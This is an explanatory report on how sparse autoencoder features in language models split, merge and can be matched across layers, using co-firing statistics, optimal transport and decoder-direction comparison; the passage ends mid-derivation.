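# Tracking how context features split and merge across layers with sparse autoencoders

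## What is a feature, and what does it mean for one to split or merge between layers?

A large language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time by passing long lists of numbers through a stack of layers. People can't interpret these numbers directly, so researchers train a small neural network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to break the numbers at one layer into a few parts, called features. A person can often name what a feature represents, such as a reference to the Golden Gate Bridge or an error in computer code.

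Most SAEs cover a single layer, so a model with 32 layers needs 32 SAEs, each with its own list of features. Tracking features across layers means working out which features in one list correspond to which features in the next. With these matches, researchers can follow a concept through the model and look for the depth at which the model combines the task in a prompt with the context of that task, such as a required format or an assigned persona.

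### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep a running vector, the residual stream, at every token position. Each layer reads this vector and adds to it, first from an attention sublayer, which brings in information from other tokens, and then from an MLP sublayer, which works on each position separately. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes the residual stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones, and notes that any one sublayer typically supplies only a small fraction of it. Much of what the vector holds at layer 9 should therefore still be there at layer 10, so we can hope to find the same feature in both places.

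In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the vector has 4,096 entries, but the model clearly represents more than 4,096 concepts. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, start from two hypotheses about how this is possible. The linear representation hypothesis is that a concept corresponds to a direction in the vector's space, usually involving many entries. The superposition hypothesis is that the model uses directions that are almost at right angles to one another. A space with thousands of dimensions can hold far more such directions than it has dimensions. An SAE is an attempt to recover these directions from examples.

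### How an SAE rebuilds a vector

Write $x$ for the residual stream at one layer and one token. The SAE has an encoder and a decoder:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder produces one number per feature, its firing strength, and nearly all of these are zero. The decoder turns the strengths back into a vector, $\hat{x}$. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder direction $d_i$ of feature $i$, so $\hat{x}$ is a sum of a few directions, weighted by firing strength, plus a constant, $b_{\text{dec}}$.

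The activation function $\sigma$ determines which features fire. Early SAEs used ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. ReLU alone leaves too many features active, so training also penalises the sum of the firing strengths, but this also weakens the features that should fire. TopK keeps the $K$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold $\theta_i$, leaves values above the threshold unchanged and sets those below it to zero.

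With TopK, a feature can be inactive on a token just because other features activated more strongly, which affects any comparison of firing patterns. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) trained its SAEs with TopK and then replaced it with a fixed threshold. On average $K$ features pass the threshold, and whether one passes doesn't depend on the others.

For a JumpReLU SAE the training loss is

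$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second counts the features active on the token, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each one. L0, the usual measure of how sparse an SAE is, is this count averaged over many tokens.

A small case shows the arithmetic. Suppose the residual stream had only three entries and the dictionary four features. Feature 1 fires on requests for JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data, and has the direction (1, 0, 0). Feature 2 fires on questions about France and has the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8). Features 3 and 4 have the directions (0, 0.8, −0.6) and (0.8, −0.6, 0). Let the encoder weights equal the decoder directions and let every bias be zero. Given $x$ = (2, 2, 3), the encoder first computes 2, 3.6, −0.2 and 0.4. ReLU would remove only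 the negative value and leave three features active. TopK with $K$ = 2 removes the 0.4 as well, and so does JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5. The decoder then gives

$$2 \times (1, 0, 0) + 3.6 \times (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (2,\ 2.16,\ 2.88)$$

The reconstruction error, $x - \hat{x}$, is the part of $x$ left over. Here it is (0, −0.16, 0.12), with a squared length of 0.04 compared with 17 for $x$, so two features explain 99.8% of the vector.

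Real SAEs fail to reconstruct much more of the vector. Templeton and colleagues trained three on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance, so up to 35% could be missing. When Zhengfu He and colleagues replaced the vector at one middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B with its reconstruction from a dictionary of about 128,000 features, the model's loss at predicting text rose by 0.162. A concept that seems to vanish between two layers may therefore still be present at the second, in the part of the vector that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

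### What the label on a feature is worth

"Feature" can mean either a unit in an SAE's dictionary or the concept that the model supposedly represents. Lieberum and colleagues call the dictionary unit a "latent" to distinguish the two. This report follows many other papers in calling it a "feature".

A second language model usually writes labels such as "Golden Gate Bridge" after reading the texts on which the feature fires most strongly. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, stress that such a label is based only on when the feature fires, not on how it affects the model's output. In their view, a feature is interpretable only if it fires reliably when the concept is in the input and changing the feature changes the concept's role in the output.

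When He and colleagues checked a sample of features by hand, about 10% had no discernible pattern. Labels also fit a feature's strong activations better than its weak ones. Templeton and colleagues found that their Golden Gate Bridge feature responded strongly almost only to the bridge, and weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. Whether a feature counts as active on a given token therefore depends partly on the threshold a researcher chooses.

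### Why feature 500 at layer 9 has no counterpart at layer 10

Training a full set of SAEs takes so much compute that most studies of features across layers rely on a few public collections. Gemma Scope, for example, took more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. The smallest collection, by Joseph Bloom, covers GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope has over 400 SAEs in its main release and over 2,000 counting the versions at different sparsity levels. Llama Scope has 256. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's newer set, which adds SAEs for chat models alongside those for the base models, and a few dictionaries that span several layers.

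| Collection | Model | Layers | Features per residual-stream dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small set | GPT-2 small | all 12 | 24,576 |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2, 2B and 9B | all 26 and all 42 | about 16,000, and 65,000 (2B) or 131,000 (9B); up to 1 million at a few layers |
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | all 32 | about 32,000 and 128,000 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | all | about 16,000 and 256,000; up to 1 million at four layers |

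Within each collection, the ordinary SAE at layer 9 and the one at layer 10 have separate weights and separate training runs. Nothing in the loss depends on the order of the features either: swap features 500 and 501, along with their weights, and the SAE rebuilds every vector exactly as before. The number 500 is an accident of training, and a new run from another random starting point would deal the numbers out afresh. (A crosscoder, one dictionary trained on several layers at once, avoids the problem by design.)

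*Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) traces a feature for panic through the first six layers of GPT-2 small. The feature is number 21891 at layer 0, then 19235, 20272, 18762, 17895 and finally 21017 at layer 5. Its activations at neighbouring layers have correlations between 0.96 and 0.99. The automatic labels would be a less reliable guide to matching the feature across layers, since the label is the word "panic" at layer 2 but words about urgency or crisis at layer 4.

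McDougall and colleagues initialized each chat-model SAE in Gemma Scope 2 with the weights of the matching base-model SAE and trained it further, so a feature keeps its number from base model to chat model at the same layer. Feature numbers don't carry over between layers, so researchers have to work out which features correspond.

A feature's strength can also change with depth. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, plotted two features across the layers of a small model, Pythia-160M. A feature for terms about visual media was strong in the early layers and then faded, while one for expressions of time grew and peaked late. An SAE at any single layer would miss the peak of at least one of them.

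### Content, context, splits and merges

A context feature responds to the context of a task, meaning its setting, whatever the task content, meaning what the prompt asks for or is about. For example, a prompt can ask "What is the capital of France?" on its own, with an instruction to answer in JSON, or after an instruction to play a pirate. The task content is the same in all three versions, but the context changes. A JSON feature would fire just as well on a request for a recipe in JSON.

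A feature splits between layers when several later features each cover part of its cases. Suppose one feature at layer 9 fires on questions about capital cities in any setting. It has split if layer 10 has one feature for such questions in plain prompts, another for the JSON version and a third for the pirate version.

Several features in earlier layers can merge into one feature in a later layer in two ways. In an OR merge, features for JSON and XML, another data format, might lead into a single feature for structured formats that fires on either. In an AND merge, the capital-city feature and the JSON feature might lead into one that fires only when a prompt has both. An AND merge produces a conjunctive feature, which fires only when a given task and a given context occur together.

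The layer-10 feature for capital-city questions in JSON is part of both a split and a merge. We see a split when we trace the capital-city feature forward, and a merge when we trace the layer-10 feature back. "Split" and "merge" describe links between features, and we need to trace those links in both directions to describe what happened.

Balcells and colleagues found something close to one branch of a split in GPT-2 small. A feature at layer 2 fires on the word "evidence" in court cases, discussions of economic causes and scientific data. A related feature at layer 4 specialises in evidence in court. The researchers have no theory of how this specialisation happens.

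### An older sense of "feature splitting"

In most of the literature, "feature splitting" means that one feature in a small dictionary is replaced by several in a larger dictionary trained on the same layer, rather than that a feature splits between layers. Later papers trace the term to *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023). Templeton and colleagues found a single "San Francisco" feature in their SAE with 1 million features, two in its place in the SAE with 4 million, and eleven finer ones in the SAE with 34 million. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) traced such families in SAEs trained on numerical summaries of scientific abstracts. They paired each feature in a larger dictionary with the feature in a smaller one whose decoder direction was most similar.

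When a wider dictionary splits one "San Francisco" feature into eleven, it describes the same vector from the language model in finer detail. A split across layers is supposed to reflect a change in the vector itself. McDougall and colleagues list matching features between adjacent layers and splitting by dictionary width as separate open problems.

Changes in the model are hard to separate from differences between the dictionaries. If the layer-10 dictionary is finer than the layer-9 dictionary on some topic, a feature will seem to split between them even if the model's representation has not changed. A coarser dictionary at layer 10 would produce a false merge. Using dictionaries of equal width and equal L0 reduces the risk, but SAEs still differ in how they distribute features over topics.

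Conjunctive features are also hard to interpret, because an SAE with spare capacity can lower its loss by storing a common combination as one feature. In the example with three entries, the JSON feature and the France feature together add $2\lambda$ to the loss. A single feature for "question about France, in JSON", pointing along (2, 2.16, 2.88) and firing at about 4.12, would reconstruct the same vector and add only $\lambda$. Lieberum and colleagues consider it plausible that wide SAEs store such combinations in competition with learning new features, and researchers have seen this happen in toy models. So a conjunctive feature at some layer could mean that the model has combined task and context there, or only that the combination was common enough for the SAE to store. In *A Is for Absorption*, Chanin describes a related fault called feature absorption, in which a feature that appears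 to track one concept fails to fire in some cases where it should.

Larger dictionaries also contain features that smaller ones lack. Templeton and colleagues found a group of earthquake features in their dictionaries of 4 million and 34 million features, but nothing related in the 1-million-feature dictionary. In Llama Scope, the wider dictionary at one middle layer has a feature specifically for Brexit, while the closest feature in the smaller dictionaries is a general one for historical movements. Even the largest dictionaries are incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in the 34-million-feature dictionary. Rare concepts are the most likely to be missing, though the model may still represent one by combining several features, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify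 New York City. If a feature at layer 10 has no predecessor at layer 9, the layer-9 dictionary may not have had room for it.

### Measuring similarity, and intervening

He et al. distinguish between describing a feature by the inputs that make it fire (the encoder view) and by its direction (the decoder view). The basic similarity measures likewise compare either the inputs that make features fire or the features' directions.

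**Cosine similarity** compares two decoder directions. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In a space with many dimensions, even low values can be meaningful. He and colleagues placed about 32,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, and the closest pair reached only 0.09, while every pair in a cluster of 36 features about wars, pandemics and other disasters scored at least 0.28. They caution that cosine similarity does not directly measure similarity of meaning.

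**Correlation** compares how strongly two features fire over many tokens. The usual version, Pearson correlation, is close to 1 when their firing strengths rise and fall together, and close to 0 when they have no linear relation.

**Jaccard overlap** is the number of tokens on which both features fire, divided by the number on which at least one fires, regardless of how strongly they fire. If one feature fires on 100 tokens, another on 80, and both on 60 of these, the overlap is 60/120, or 0.5. A clean split scores low on this measure. For example, when a feature that fires on 100 tokens divides evenly into four, each new feature's overlap with the original is only 0.25.

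All of these measures are computed without intervening on the model. Researchers also use two kinds of intervention. One is **ablation**, in which they remove a feature's contribution from the residual stream, usually by setting its firing strength to zero, and see what changes downstream. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a sentence in which John says he wants to be alone, followed by "John feels". The two features whose removal most weakened the answer "sad" were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. A feature can fire strongly and still have little effect on the output. In this example, two other features fired more strongly on average than the sadness feature, but removing them weakened the answer less. They respond to the word "alone" and to "be" in phrases like "want to be".

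In **steering**, researchers add or subtract a feature's direction, or hold the feature's strength at a chosen value, and watch the model's output. Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge when the feature for the bridge was held at ten times its maximum strength. Ronge and colleagues reproduced the basic effect on Llama 3.1 with public SAEs, but found that it depended heavily on the layer, the steering strength and the surrounding text.

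## How can features be matched across layers by what makes them fire?

If a feature at layer 9 and a feature at layer 10 track the same thing, they should fire on the same tokens. One way to match features is therefore to run a lot of text through the model, record which features fire at each layer, and look for pairs that fire together. Balcells and colleagues did this for all of GPT-2 small in October 2024, using Joseph Bloom's SAEs. Each of the 12 layers has 24,576 features, so there are more than 6 billion feature pairs to compare across neighbouring layers.

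They used 10 million tokens of text from the Pile, a large public dataset. Saving every firing strength would have required storing about 3 trillion numbers, so they kept running totals for each pair of features instead. The method needs this much text because most features rarely fire. With 2 million tokens, at least 96% of the pairs between layers 4 and 5 fired together ten times or fewer, and with 10 million tokens 86% still did. Increasing the sample to 100 million tokens changed the correlations by only 0.0002 on average, but this is weak evidence that the strong matches are stable, since nearly all pairs have a correlation close to zero whatever the sample. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, cite the amount of data as a drawback and match features by decoder direction instead.

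### Four measures of firing together

Pearson correlation uses the firing strengths themselves. If $u_t$ and $d_t$ are the strengths of the earlier and the later feature on token $t$, with averages $\bar u$ and $\bar d$, it is

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (u_t - \bar u)(d_t - \bar d)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (u_t - \bar u)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (d_t - \bar d)^2}}$$

The other three measures only need to know whether a feature is active. Some features never fire as strongly as others do routinely, so a single cut-off for all of them would not work. Balcells and colleagues count a feature as active on a token if it reaches at least 20% of its own maximum. Let $A$ be the set of tokens on which the earlier feature is active and $B$ the set for the later one. Then

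$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A|} \qquad \text{necessity} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|B|} \qquad \text{Jaccard} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Sufficiency is how often the later feature fires when the earlier one does. Necessity is how often the earlier feature fires when the later one does. Both are shares of observed firings, and, despite the names, neither shows that one feature causes the other.

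Jaccard overlap carries no information beyond these two. Since $|A \cup B| = |A| + |B| - |A \cap B|$, dividing by $|A \cap B|$ gives

$$\frac{1}{\text{Jaccard}} = \frac{1}{\text{sufficiency}} + \frac{1}{\text{necessity}} - 1$$

Jaccard similarity is high only when the other two measures are both high. A low value doesn't identify which of them is low, so it can't distinguish a split from a merge.

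### What each event looks like

When a feature passes through unchanged, $A$ and $B$ are the same set and all three ratios are 1. In a clean split, each later feature fires only where the earlier one did, so $B$ lies inside $A$ and necessity is 1. Sufficiency is the share of the earlier feature's tokens on which that later feature also fires. In an OR merge, each earlier set lies inside the later one, so sufficiency is 1 and necessity is the share of the later feature's tokens on which that earlier feature fires. In an AND merge, the later feature fires only where all of its predecessors do, so necessity is 1 for each of them, but each predecessor also fires on many other tokens.

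| Event | Sufficiency | Necessity | Condition on the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-through | near 1 | near 1 | none |
| Split | a share of the earlier feature's tokens | near 1 | the later features together cover the earlier one |
| OR merge | near 1 | a share of the later feature's tokens | the earlier features together cover the later one |
| AND merge | below 1 | near 1 for each earlier feature | the later feature fires whenever all the earlier ones do |

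A single link can't distinguish a split from an AND merge, because both have high necessity and lower sufficiency. They differ in the other features involved, which the last column describes.

Suppose an earlier feature fires on 200 tokens, and one later feature fires on 120 of these and another on the remaining 80. Necessity is 1 for both later features (120/120 and 80/80). Sufficiency is 0.6 and 0.4, which add up to 1 because the later features cover all 200 tokens without overlapping. Jaccard overlap is also 0.6 and 0.4. A researcher who accepts only pairs with a Jaccard overlap above, say, 0.9 would match none of the three features, and would record one disappearance and two births instead of a split.

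Correlation has the same problem. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) analyze a clean split, in which each later feature fires exactly as strongly as the original on its part of the tokens. They define a feature's "energy" as its average squared firing strength. A later feature that takes over a share $s$ of the energy has a similarity of $\sqrt{s}$ to the original. Their similarity is correlation without subtracting the averages, which makes almost no difference for features this rare. If all 200 tokens have the same firing strength, the two later features score $\sqrt{0.6} \approx 0.77$ and $\sqrt{0.4} \approx 0.63$, and an even split would give 0.71 for each. To reach 0.95, a later feature has to take over at least 90% of the energy, and the researcher would then record a pass-through plus one new feature.

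### False predecessors

Necessity picks up splits that the symmetric measures miss, but a feature that is nearly always on also passes the test, even when it is unrelated to the later feature. If an earlier feature fires on 99% of all tokens, it will by chance be active on about 99% of the tokens where any later feature fires. Low sufficiency doesn't rule it out, because a genuine AND merge can have low sufficiency too. A better check is to divide necessity by the earlier feature's overall firing rate. The always-on feature then scores about 1, the value expected by chance, while the feature that fires on 200 of 10 million tokens scores 50,000.

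Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, find that many SAE features fire very often and reappear when researchers retrain the SAE. Some track real properties, such as a token's position in the text, so deleting all of these features would lose information.

In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) studied the consequences within a single dictionary, where the same ratio is used to decide whether one feature is the "parent" of another. They found a feature with no discernible meaning that fires on about 20% of tokens, and most of the rarer features they could interpret fired only when it did. Chance would give a necessity of 0.2, so dividing by the firing rate lowers the score but doesn't remove the link. A second feature, for expressions of time such as "today" and "morning", passed as the parent of a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat"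 because it fired very weakly on those words too. The 20% cut-off that Balcells and colleagues use should remove many matches of this second kind. To remove both kinds, *Tree SAE* also requires that the decoder directions of parent and child both point towards the child's concept.

Rare features cause the opposite problem. If a later feature fires only three times in the whole sample, any earlier feature that happens to fire on those three tokens gets a necessity of 1. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026), which builds hierarchies from similar ratios, drops every feature that fires on fewer than 20 of 500,000 samples. Balcells and colleagues warn that links based on fewer than about ten joint firings could be spurious.

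### How many features survive from one layer to the next

Balcells and colleagues count a feature as passed through if its correlation with some feature at the next layer is at least 0.95. A feature disappears if it has no such match at the next layer, and appears if it has none at the previous layer. By this count, more than half of the features appear or disappear at each layer, and about 80% do in the later layers. They suggest that early layers may build up features for later use, and that the model then drops them.

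The figures depend heavily on the threshold, which an experimenter chose by inspection. Starting at a correlation of 0.5, the experimenter looked at random pairs near that value, judged from the automatic labels whether the two features had the same meaning, and adjusted the threshold until it settled near 0.95. GPT-3.5 wrote those labels, and some are plainly wrong. In one pair with a correlation of 0.99, one label is about padding and cushioning and the other is about objects with flat surfaces, but the earlier feature fires on the words "pad" and "pads". Horn and Elliott (2024), in *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging*, sort features into the same three groups when comparing a small model before and after further training. They also chose their threshold by inspection, but settled on 0.80.

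Some pairs with correlations between those two values look like the same feature becoming narrower. Balcells and colleagues list a feature at layer 8 for long sequences of digits and one at layer 9 for phone numbers, with a correlation of 0.82. With a threshold of 0.95, this pair counts as one feature disappearing and another appearing. They don't report how many of their appearances and disappearances are really splits or merges, so "more than half" is best read as an upper limit on the share of features the model replaces, rather than an estimate.

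The SAEs also change with depth. *Browse these SAE Features on Neuronpedia*, the post that released Bloom's SAEs, gives an L0 of about 12 at layer 0, rising to 71 at layer 9 and dropping to 54 at layer 10. Bloom used the same sparsity penalty at every layer, but the residual stream's vectors grow longer with depth, which in effect weakens the penalty in later layers. In layers 0 to 3, between 14% and 20% of the features never fire. These differences between the SAEs could explain part of the turnover. Turnover also doesn't always rise towards the end, since Laptev and colleagues found fewer new features in the last layers of Gemma 2 2B when they matched by decoder direction.

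### AND, OR and the word "evidence"

To find merges, Balcells and colleagues used necessity and sufficiency scores, looking for later features with exactly two predecessors scoring at least 0.999. If both scores are for necessity, the two predecessors are active together on at least 99.8% of the later feature's tokens, because each can be inactive on at most 0.1%. The possible error grows with each additional predecessor, so the method works best for small groups.

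| Type | Earlier features | Later feature |
|---|---|---|
| AND, layers 1 to 2 | Baltic places and countries; place names, especially in Estonia | mentions of Estonia |
| AND, layers 1 to 2 | animals, specifically sheep; the word "Lamb" | mentions of lamb |
| OR, layers 0 to 1 | organisations with "Life" in their names; terms such as MetLife Stadium and Half-Life | the word "Life" |
| OR, layers 1 to 2 | current status or ongoing actions; current states or occurrences | the word "currently" |

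Repeating the search with correlation and Jaccard similarity produced groups that made less sense. One Jaccard group linked two features, one for political party names (especially the Republican Party) and one for events, to a feature for the Communist Party in a later layer.

These searches test only half of what an AND or an OR requires. High necessity shows that mentions of Estonia occur only where both earlier features are active, but not that the Estonia feature fires whenever both are. Two broad features that each include Estonia would give the same result even if the model never combined them. Likewise, the OR search shows that the "Life" feature fires whenever either predecessor does, but it might also fire when neither does.

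*When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) comes closer to a full AND test, though within a single dictionary. It describes a feature with three broader parents, one of which responds to "appeal" and "appellant". The child fires on only 11%, 38% and 5% of the tokens where the respective parents fire. All three parents fire together on over 90% of the child's tokens, and their joint firing identifies those tokens much more precisely than any one parent does. Researchers matching features across layers could make the same calculation by treating the overlap of two earlier-layer features as a single feature and measuring its sufficiency.

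None of the gates in GPT-2 small combines a task with a context. They involve words and names, and they occur in the first few layers of a small model not trained to follow instructions. A conjunctive feature for capital-city questions in JSON would have the same AND signature, but finding it would require text in which tasks and formats vary independently. If every question about capitals in the sample also asked for JSON, a feature for the question and a feature for the combination would fire on the same tokens.

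Balcells and colleagues found splits when they looked at groups of features instead of pairs. They treated features as nodes in a network, weighted the links by similarity, and ran standard algorithms to find densely connected communities. Many communities are chains with one feature per layer. In others, a general feature leads to several narrower ones. The court-evidence feature at layer 4 belongs to one of these, and the team's short summary, *Analyzing how SAE features evolve across a forward pass*, describes the later features as detecting "evidence" in mutually exclusive contexts. In a second community, a layer 5 feature for "special" in several contexts leads to a layer 7 feature for "Special" in the job titles of law enforcement officials. Both communities came from necessity links, as expected from the table of signatures. But a community can mix concepts, and one built from correlations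 combined the names Allen and Adams.

### Do vanished features hide in the reconstruction error?

Balcells and colleagues tested whether vanished features remain in the next SAE's reconstruction error. They took features whose necessity was below 0.4 for every feature at the next layer. For each one, they measured how much of the next SAE's reconstruction error lay along the feature's old decoder direction on the tokens where the feature fired. If the model still represented the concept along that direction but the SAE missed it, this part of the error should grow with the feature's firing strength. They found no sign of this, and suggest that the features may have split or merged with others.

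The features in this test cannot have split cleanly, because a clean split gives each later feature a necessity of 1 and the test required necessity to stay below 0.4. A merge of three or more similar-sized features into one would meet that criterion, since each would account for about a third or less of the later feature's firings. The test would also miss a concept that the next layer keeps but represents in a different direction.

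They also tested whether statistically linked features are also causally linked. For each measure, they took ten feature pairs at each level of similarity for each pair of layers. They then set the earlier feature to zero and recorded the change in the later one, adding back the earlier SAE's reconstruction error so that it would not affect the result. The average effect rose with all four measures, least clearly with Jaccard, though they describe the relation for correlation as weak. This may be partly because they removed one feature at a time. When two earlier features both drive a later one, removing only one may change little.

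### Comparing the contexts instead of the tokens

All four measures need the two features to fire on the same tokens. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) avoids this requirement by comparing the model's internal vectors at the tokens where each feature fires. Two features can then match if they fire in similar contexts, even with no token in common.

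One method describes each feature by the 500 tokens on which it fires most strongly. Each token's weight is the feature's firing strength on that token divided by the total over all 500, so the weights add up to 1 and don't change if all the strengths are multiplied by a constant. To compare a feature at layer 5 with one at layer 6, both sets of tokens must be represented in the same space. Every token passes through both layers, so the method uses the layer-6 vectors for both sets.

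Each feature is now a cloud of weighted points. The distance between two clouds is the least work it takes to turn one into the other, where work is the weight moved times the distance moved. If $z_p$ and $z_q$ are the vectors of tokens in the two clouds, and $\pi_{pq}$ is the weight moved from $p$ to $q$, then

$$D(i,j) = \min_{\pi} \sum_{p,q} \pi_{pq}\, \lVert z_p - z_q \rVert$$

The amounts leaving each point in the first cloud must add up to that point's weight, and the amounts arriving at each point in the second cloud must add up to that point's weight. This is the optimal transport problem, and the resulting distance is called the Wasserstein distance.

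Suppose, for example, that the vectors lie on a line. Feature $i$ fires equally on tokens at positions 0 and 4, feature $j$ equally on tokens at 1 and 5, and feature $k$ only on tokens at 2. Features $i$ and $j$ share no tokens, so their Jaccard overlap is 0. But the distance between them is only 1, because half the weight moves from 0 to 1 and the other half from 4 to 5. The distance between $i$ and $k$ is 2. Comparing only the average positions would give the opposite ranking, since $i$ and $k$ both average 2 and $j$ averages 3.

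Solving the transport problem for every pair of features would take too long. For each feature at the later layer, the algorithm first uses average positions to find the 25 nearest candidates at the earlier layer. It then estimates the transport distance to each candidate with the Sinkhorn algorithm, a fast approximation, and picks the closest one. Because each later feature receives exactly one predecessor, the method can show splits, where two later features share a predecessor, but not merges. Without a cut-off on the distance, no feature counts as new.

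Cao and colleagues tested 100 features for each pair of layers, using their own residual-stream SAEs for GPT-2 and Gemma Scope's SAEs for the MLP outputs of Gemma 2 2B. The same language model labelled the features and judged whether the labels of matched features were similar. The table gives the percentage of matches it accepted, alongside the percentages for two other methods, one that chooses the most similar decoder direction and one that uses gradients to estimate each earlier feature's contribution to the later one.

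| Layers matched | Transport | Decoder direction | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 5 and 6 | 68.2 | 66.2 | 8.6 |
| GPT-2, 5 and 11 | 23.2 | 20.0 | 10.6 |
| GPT-2, 0 and 11 | 17.2 | 12.4 | 6.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 13 | 58.6 | 20.4 | 27.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 25 | 33.6 | 10.0 | 13.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 0 and 25 | 34.8 | 8.4 | 11.6 |

The large advantage appears only in Gemma, where the SAEs cover MLP outputs. An MLP output is only what one layer adds, so we have less reason to expect its directions to line up with the next layer's than we do in the residual stream. For neighbouring layers of GPT-2's residual stream, the case closest to the study by Balcells and colleagues, the lead is two points. That is too small to be meaningful, because the same setting scored 72.2 instead of 68.2 when Cao and colleagues reran it for another comparison. Between distant layers, every method fails on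 most features.

Cao and colleagues didn't compare transport with plain correlation of firing strengths, so it remains unclear whether transport's added complexity improves on the simplest method. The judge also worked from labels based on the tokens where features fire, which probably favours a method that uses those tokens over one that uses only weights. It is also unclear how much the full cloud of points contributes. When they replaced each cloud with its average position, the score fell slightly for neighbouring layers, to 66.4 in GPT-2 and 55.2 in Gemma. But it rose from 17.2 to 19.6 for layers 0 and 11 of GPT-2, and from 33.6 to 39.6 for layers 12 and 25 of Gemma.

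Stronger evidence for the method comes from features with a known meaning. Cao and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B all 100 sums of two single digits and recorded which features of one MLP layer fired on the equals sign. The sums on which a feature fires show what it tracks, such as whether the first number is 5. Since every prompt was a sum, a method that recognised only "arithmetic" would have failed to match these features correctly. Ten volunteers, who didn't know which method had produced which match, rated the transport matches well above the others.

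### Grouping the nodes of a circuit

Researchers can use the same distance to simplify a feature circuit, a graph of the features across all layers that contribute to a particular output. Such a graph can have hundreds of nodes, many of them near-copies of one concept at successive layers, and researchers usually sort them by hand into groups called supernodes. Cao and colleagues instead concatenate each token's vectors from all layers, calculate the transport distance between every two nodes, and group the nodes with a standard clustering algorithm.

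On the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", they grouped 50 nodes into 7 supernodes similar to those people had made by hand. In a test on 200 circuits, a language model captioned each supernode from some of its features, then tried to pick out the rest from a mixture in which half belonged to other supernodes. With 50 nodes in 5 groups, it was right 60% of the time for Gemma using transport, compared with 58% when a language model did the grouping and 52% using decoder directions. For GPT-2, transport and decoder directions tied at 69%. Guessing would score about 50%, so the Gemma groups are only modestly coherent.

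### Sharing out a whole dictionary

Cao and colleagues use optimal transport to move weight between the contexts of two features, which gives one distance per pair. Suvorikova and colleagues instead use it to move energy between the features of two whole dictionaries. Each feature starts with its share of its dictionary's total energy, and the penalty for moving energy between two features is small if their firing patterns are similar. The solution gives the fraction of each feature's energy that goes to each feature in the other dictionary.

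If the split of 200 tokens into 120 and 80 is considered alone and firing strengths are equal, the fractions are 0.6 and 0.4. No threshold is needed to decide whether the features match. In a full dictionary, other features compete for the same energy, so the fractions may be less clean. Suvorikova and colleagues compare SAEs trained at the same point in a model, but the costs based on firing need only strengths on shared tokens, so the calculation could also be used between layers. A feature that is new at the later layer would be a problem, because the method would have to fill its share with energy from earlier features, whether or not they are related. Only the high cost of moving that energy would indicate that the feature was new.

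## How can features be matched from the autoencoders' weights alone?

Matching features by when they fire takes millions of tokens, and the result depends on the text. Researchers can instead compare the autoencoders' decoder directions, which doesn't require running the model. Each layer leaves most of the residual stream in place, so a concept that survives to the next layer should keep roughly the same direction. Balcells and colleagues tried this comparison early in their work on GPT-2 small but dropped it because the first results looked unpromising. They noted that the model might gradually reorganise the residual stream, changing what a direction means, and that comparing weights ignores the data that pass through the model.

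The cosine similarity between two features' directions doesn't determine whether they fire together, as Suvorikova and colleagues prove with two small constructions. In the first, two features share a direction, but one fires when the model uses that direction weakly and the other when it uses it strongly. Their cosine similarity is 1, yet they never fire together. In the second, two directions at right angles always appear together with equal strength, so the features fire identically but have a cosine similarity of 0. Weight matching takes less compute than measuring co-firing, but it measures a different relationship.

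### SAE Match: one partner for every feature

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, start from the idea that neighbouring dictionaries hold much the same features in a different order. Their method, SAE Match, looks for the reordering, or permutation, that brings the two lists closest together. If $d_i^A$ is the direction of feature $i$ at layer A, and $\pi(i)$ is its partner at layer B, the best permutation minimises the total squared distance between partners:

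$$\min_{\pi} \sum_i \lVert d_i^{A} - d_{\pi(i)}^{B} \rVert^2$$

Each squared distance equals the two squared lengths minus twice the dot product of the vectors. A permutation uses every feature exactly once, so the lengths add up to the same total whatever the pairing. Minimising the distance therefore means maximising the sum of the dot products:

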